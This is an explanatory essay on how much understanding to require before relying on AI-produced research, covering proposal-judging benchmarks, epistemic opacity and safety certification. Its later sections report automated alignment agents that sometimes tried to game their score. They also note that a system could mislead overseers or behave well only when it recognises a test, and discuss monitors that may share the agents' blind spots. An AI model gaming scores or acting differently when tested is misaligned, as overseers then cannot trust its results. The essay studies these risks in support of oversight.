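### Who can judge a proposal?

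Whoever sets the topic or approves the plan has to tell good proposals from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts that each described a research problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

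Before discussion, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements made with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs. In each, a confident researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would make the same choice 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best of the models they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the pairs, and the others did about as well as guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above chance.

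Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If both figures come from the same set-up, it judged only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs correctly, where both proposals answered the same prompt. That is well below chance, which suggests a consistent preference for the wrong thing. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the prompt improved accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

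Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at predicting which proposals experts would prefer, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Being better at carrying out tasks evidently doesn't make a model better at this kind of prediction. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% figure also makes the experts look better than they should, because it applies to pairs selected for a clear difference. On an ordinary pair, their first impressions agreed little more often than chance. If a laboratory asks one expert to choose a system's next project, the choice therefore depends heavily on which expert it asks. Having two experts discuss the choice is an easy way to improve it.

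Both TASTE and IdeaTaste measure agreement with people, and nobody has established which of the 135 proposals would have led to good research. A laboratory could find out for its own field by running small pilot studies on a random selection of proposals, including some its experts and models had rejected, and comparing the results with the earlier judgements.

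## How much understanding to require before relying on a result

Overseers may have to decide whether to use a result that has passed every available check but that nobody understands. Philosophers of science call the underlying problem epistemic opacity, a term from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. A process is opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether its results are justified. It is essentially opaque if that person could never know all of this. A neural network is opaque even though anyone with the file can read every weight, because the weights don't show what rule the network follows or how that rule relates to the subject being studied.

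On this definition, opacity depends on the person and the time. The gravitational-wave detector with the extra ring was opaque to the physicists studying it for months before they understood it. Most of the disagreement is about when opacity matters.

### Relying on a good track record

The physicist David Sutherland puts reproducibility ahead of interpretability, but he told Malone that he still expects a person to steer automated research and act as a "sanity check", much as a supervisor does with a doctoral student. Admir Greljo, another physicist in the same article, goes further. He sees no basic obstacle to fully autonomous science, because people could repeat a machine's calculations and test its predictions. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a more careful version of this argument in 2018, arguing that people can justifiably trust an opaque simulation if it belongs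 to a reliable process. The signs of reliability include tests against known solutions, results that survive changes in the assumptions, and a history of success.

Particle physicists already work partly in this way. During the search for the Higgs boson, machine learning programs separated rare signals from much more common collisions that looked similar. Malone cites a review which found that physicists would have needed 15% to 125% more data to reach the same sensitivity without these programs. Physicists had predicted the signals from theory, so they could test the programs on simulated collisions whose origin they knew.

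Newer programs learn what ordinary collisions look like and flag anything else. The ATLAS experiment at CERN reported a search of this kind in 2024 and found no significant deviation from accepted theory. If such a program does flag an anomaly, its record on known particles will be little help in deciding whether the cause is a new particle or a fault in the detector. A track record covers only cases like those already tested, which is also why the orbit-predicting transformer could predict planets' orbits but fail on forces.

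### Opaque models as a source of ideas

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity does no harm when a model only suggests what to investigate. Philosophers have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which a scientist arrives at a claim, from the context of justification, in which the scientist defends it. A scientist can therefore arrive at a claim through an opaque model and still defend it by ordinary means.

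Duede's best example is a 2021 study of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot partly by the geometry of the space around it and partly by algebraic quantities, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected a connection between the two but had no clear idea of its form. The work went as follows:

1. The researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. It was right for about 78% of held-out knots, compared with 25% for guessing.
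2. They measured how strongly the network's error responded to each input. Three inputs mattered most: the two parts of a complex number $\mu$, and another number, $\lambda$.
3. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, equal to the real part of $\lambda/\mu$, and guessed how it related to the signature.
4. They constructed knots that broke their first guess, revised it, and proved the revised version.

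The theorem states that for every hyperbolic knot $K$ (a large class of knots),

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature, $c$ is a fixed constant, $\text{vol}$ is the volume of the space around the knot and $\text{inj}$ measures how narrow that space becomes. The proof makes no use of the network, so a reader who distrusts neural networks can still accept the theorem.

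The other example, a network that predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur, is weaker. It scored 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while the existing theory scored 0.583. Duede credits it with pointing seismologists to physical quantities they had overlooked. But Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo had reported in *Nature* in 2019 that a model with only two adjustable numbers did equally well. Researchers didn't need to interpret the network to learn that a simpler model could match it, which supports Duede's argument, but someone had to think of trying one.

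Duede accepts that opacity matters when a model's output is the finding, and gives protein structure prediction as an example. People often have to treat the output as the finding when a system uses non-standard variables, too. In the knot theory work, every input to the network already had a name, so mathematicians could restate the hint they got from the network in their own terms and prove something about it. They could not have done that if the hint had involved a quantity nobody could define.

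### Evidence that links a model to the world

Duede holds that when a network's output is itself the finding, we could fully justify it only by seeing the network's reasoning. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that evidence from outside the model usually matters more.

Sullivan starts with a model that has no hidden parts. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin when fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. This shows how mild preferences could divide a city, but to claim that they did divide a particular city, a researcher needs evidence about how people there choose their homes. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", and knowing more about a program that runs the model does not reduce it.

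Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One tells melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, so the link is strong, at least for the mostly white patients in the training data.
- Another predicts future illnesses from medical records. It did badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The link is uncertain.
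- A third was reported to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given one photograph set from a gay man and one from a straight man, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time, and it did so 83% of the time for women. Its developers presented this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also picked up grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with that theory.

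High accuracy therefore supported a medical use in the first case but gave almost no support to the theory in the third, although the two networks were equally opaque. The comparison is persuasive, but the third case also shows why looking inside a network can help. The developers learned about the grooming by checking which parts of the photographs affected the result. Without that check, they might not have known which link to question.

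Some philosophers accept Sullivan's argument for modest kinds of understanding but deny that an opaque model can explain *why* something happens. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's argument on different grounds and treats opaque neural networks as phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves without giving its mechanism. Before Newton, Kepler's laws were such a model, and astronomers had good reason to use them.

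Earlier research may not have established a link for a non-standard variable. Overseers then have to establish one through new experiments, which is slower than consulting a textbook but doesn't require a name for the variable.

### Testing whether anyone understands

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every experiment. They think scientists would welcome it but still want to know how it worked. They describe the missing understanding using a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who understands gases as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure, because faster molecules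 hit the walls harder and more often.

By this standard, a machine could discover the best battery material without adding to scientific understanding. Chemists would also need a principle they could apply to other materials.

A practical advantage of this criterion is that people can test it. Suppose a chemist claims to understand a machine's new variable. Before anyone runs the model, a colleague describes ten unfamiliar compounds and asks whether the variable will be higher or lower than average for each. If the two answers are equally likely, someone who guesses will get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. The chemist can pass the test without being able to define the variable well. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero improved at its puzzles without being able to put its concepts into words.

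Krenn and colleagues also ask when a *machine* understands. They require that it can recognise a theory's consequences without full calculation and use them in a new setting, and that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. The second condition is useful for oversight but questionable as part of a definition, because a machine whose concepts nobody could learn would fail it however well the machine used those concepts. Krenn and Champion (2026) now call for measures of understanding that don't take people as the model. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, similarly argue that a system can count as a discoverer without humanlike understanding. For someone deciding whether to rely on a result, whether the machine deserves credit matters much less than whether some human can tell when the result will fail.

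People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices worked. Their ratings fell once they had tried. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, apply this to science and describe three illusions:

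- An illusion of explanatory depth, in which scientists think they understand something more deeply than they do.
- An illusion of exploratory breadth, in which they think they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit AI tools.
- An illusion of objectivity, in which they think a tool has no point of view, although it carries those of its developers and training data.

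Messeri and Crockett warn of a science in which "we produce more but understand less". They doubt that better models would solve this problem, since more convincing tools may attract more misplaced trust, but they don't oppose all use of AI in research.

The warning applies to interpretation as much as to opaque models, because a short formula or a tidy label can make people feel they understand more than they do. Asking them to predict new cases guards against this, since a false sense of understanding doesn't help them predict correctly.

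*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping human understanding even if machines become the better researchers. First, understanding is one of the aims of science, and people can't acquire it by taking someone's word, as they can with a fact. Second, until people can independently confirm that AI systems are reliable, they need checks that don't rest entirely on those systems, and such checks require people who understand the subject. The second reason should matter even to someone who cares only about correct results, because a field that accepted opaque findings for thirty years might have nobody left who could notice errors in them.

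### What theoretical computer scientists now ask for

Theoretical computer science has had to choose between these positions sooner than most fields, because AI now produces many of its proofs. A proof assistant can establish that a proof is valid, but some researchers want more than validity.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. Each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November.

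The video works somewhat like Rozenblit and Keil's experiment, since authors may discover gaps in their understanding when they try to explain a proof. But it is a weak test because authors can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, whereas live questions are harder to prepare for. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty to use live questions in hiring. They urge committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Neither rule is a way of finding errors, since someone might explain a false theorem well or fail to explain a true one.

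A paper from the same month shows a division of labour close to the one Duede describes. In it, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest total length of cable that joins a group of towns. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

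Only the first of those jobs was necessary to show that the algorithm works. Simplifying and clarifying it gave other people a chance to understand and reuse it. Researchers working without AI have also proved results about the same problem that they only partly understood. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that it was, to within a constant factor, as fast as any possible one, but they couldn't say how fast that was.

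### Matching scrutiny to possible harm

The amount of understanding to require also depends on what happens if the result is wrong. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk. Suppose relying on a correct result brings a benefit $B$, relying on a wrong one does harm $H$, and ignoring the result does neither. If $p$ is the probability that the result is wrong, relying on it is worthwhile on average when

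$$(1-p)\,B > p\,H, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the benefit and the harm are equal, the result only has to be more likely right than wrong. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the chance of error has to be below 10%.

In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan uses this reasoning to support two demands that grow with the stakes: more outside evidence linking the model to its subject, and more transparency, so that people can confirm what the model responds to. A researcher choosing between a method of interpretation that takes fewer resources and a more reliable one that takes more should use the more reliable one when errors could do serious harm. Sullivan is writing about when to accept a model as an explanation and sets aside when to deploy it, but the argument applies at least as well to deployment, where most of the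 harm would occur.

The demand for transparency is harder to meet than the demand for evidence. Sullivan notes that interpretation methods can mislead. For example, a map of the image regions that influenced a network can look the same whichever answer the map is meant to explain. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should therefore use models that people can read from the start, which are often about as accurate as opaque ones. The aftershock case illustrates why people should look for a readable model before arguing over an opaque one. When no readable model performs as well, people have to weigh the harm of errors against the harm of refusing a tool that might help.

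The formula also needs a value for $p$, and tests can estimate it only for conditions like those tested. Interpretation is most useful here because it can show in advance which changes would raise the error rate, such as new scanners for the X-ray models.

Xiangru Tang and colleagues similarly argued in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that developers of AI scientists should prioritize safeguards over autonomy. They sorted the risks by the user's intent, the field of science and what the system's actions could affect. An agent that orders chemicals needs closer control than one that sorts old data, even if both run on the same language model.

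Somebody has to decide which harms count and how much evidence is enough. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* treats this as partly a value judgment that scientists and the people affected may need to make together, and not as a decision to leave to AI.

### When the result is a safety method

The hardest case is research that produces methods for making AI systems safe. If such a method is wrong, it may lead people to trust a dangerous system.

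Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes a test of whether AI agents can do this kind of research. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The study measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

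$w$ is the weak teacher's score, $s$ is the strong model's score after learning from the weak teacher, and $c$ is the best score the strong model could reach. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%. A PGR of 0.23 would mean the strong model scored 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean it scored 79.4%.

Two researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, each with a slightly different starting suggestion, using a shared forum and a server that scored their ideas. They reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

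The methods worked less well elsewhere. On tasks the agents had not seen, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. It thinks this may reflect the limits of an early trial of a single idea, but also says the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. The agents also sometimes tried to game the score.

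Anthropic could still interpret what the agents had done, but it warns that this may change as models' ideas become harder to verify or become corrupted in ways people struggle to detect. It says the result could be an "alien science". It expects the bottleneck in such research to move from coming up with ideas to evaluating them.

The result is also hard to apply to the situation it imitates, in which people are the weak teachers. The researchers could calculate the PGR that guided the agents because they had the correct answers, which nobody will have in that situation. A method found using the PGR might still work there, but the reason to think so would have to come from understanding why it worked before.

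A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), required more explanation from the agents. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of small models. Before training anything, each agent had to write a short paper giving its method, reasons and data. The system froze the paper before any results came in, so the agent could not invent a justification afterwards. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.

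This is a sensible rule for any discovery system, but the papers describe a training recipe and the reason for trying it without explaining what changed inside the trained model. The monitor also ran on the same language model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. The researchers chose faults that public tests can measure. They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated research is more dangerous where results are hard to judge, because reviewers can miss errors.

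### Research that experiments can't judge

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a single number, as in Anthropic's April study. In ordinary empirical science, people have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with more experiments or check it with mathematics. Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" for work such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, where experiments and mathematics don't help much and people can only evaluate ideas by thinking and arguing about them.

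The distinction depends on how the work can be tested, not on the kind of thinking it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could check, so it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Safety research includes both kinds. Researchers can test whether a training method reduces lying on a set of questions, but it is much harder to test an argument that a system more capable than any yet built would remain safe.

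Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part, because people have a good record of judging work in biology and physics. Their record is worse in philosophy, where disagreements last for centuries. Carlsmith hopes that large amounts of automated empirical work would produce better ways to evaluate the rest, for instance by studying how AI systems behave on tasks people can check and how far that behaviour carries over to tasks they can't. Carlsmith accepts that this could fail if the systems were deliberately misleading their overseers.

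Critics reply that experiments depend on conceptual work more than this division suggests. One cites two repeatable measurements of how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a signalling chemical, one of about 1 millisecond and the other of about 10. The shorter figure may measure how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between the cells, which isn't the same as reabsorption. Repeating the experiments would never reveal that. Carlsmith answers that an experiment can test this explanation once someone proposes it.

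That answer works when a system points out what is missing. If the system reports that nothing is missing, there may be no particular claim to test. Noticing that disorder was missing from A-Lab's predictions required chemists who knew the subject well. A safety argument is especially prone to this problem because its conclusion is that no serious danger has been overlooked.

### An illustration: one kind of model, three uses

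Suppose a network predicts well on held-out data, but nobody can name the variable it relies on most. The table lists what one might require before using such a model for each of three purposes. It is an illustration with invented figures, and no regulator or laboratory has adopted it.

| | Ranking experiments | Treating patients | Certifying another AI system as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit if right, compared with harm if wrong | 10 to 1 | 1 to 99 | 1 to about a million |
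| Highest acceptable chance of error | 91% | 1% | About 1 in a million |
| Trials without a failure needed to support that | None | About 300 | About 3 million |
| Evidence from outside the model | Results from some low-ranked experiments | A randomised trial in several hospitals | Tests on systems with faults that an independent team has planted |
| Understanding required | None of the model itself | What it responds to, and which patients it doesn't cover | Why the method works, and when it would stop working |
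| Decision if nobody can interpret it | Use it | Use it within the limits of the trial and monitor the results | Don't certify |

The second row comes from the formula for $p$. The third uses the fact that if $n$ independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

A model that is usually wrong can still be worth using to rank experiments, because a failed experiment costs little and every success gets its own test. Duede defends this use.

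Medicine has long accepted treatments without a known mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Trials can supply the link that Sullivan asks for, but deciding where the results apply still requires some knowledge of what the model responds to. A patient with an untreatable disease might reasonably accept a higher chance of error, which would change the figures in the table.

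Certification is different because the trials may be impossible. Running three million tests on a computer program would be expensive but perhaps feasible. However, the tests would have to resemble real use, and a system that can recognise a test might behave well only while being tested. The system to be certified may also be more capable than any used in the trials. More tests of the same kind wouldn't fix either problem, so the case for safety has to rest on an explanation that people other than the developer can examine.

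Overseers could still use the uninterpreted model to raise alarms. They can investigate any system it flags as dangerous, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent investigating. But they should not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that a system is safe.
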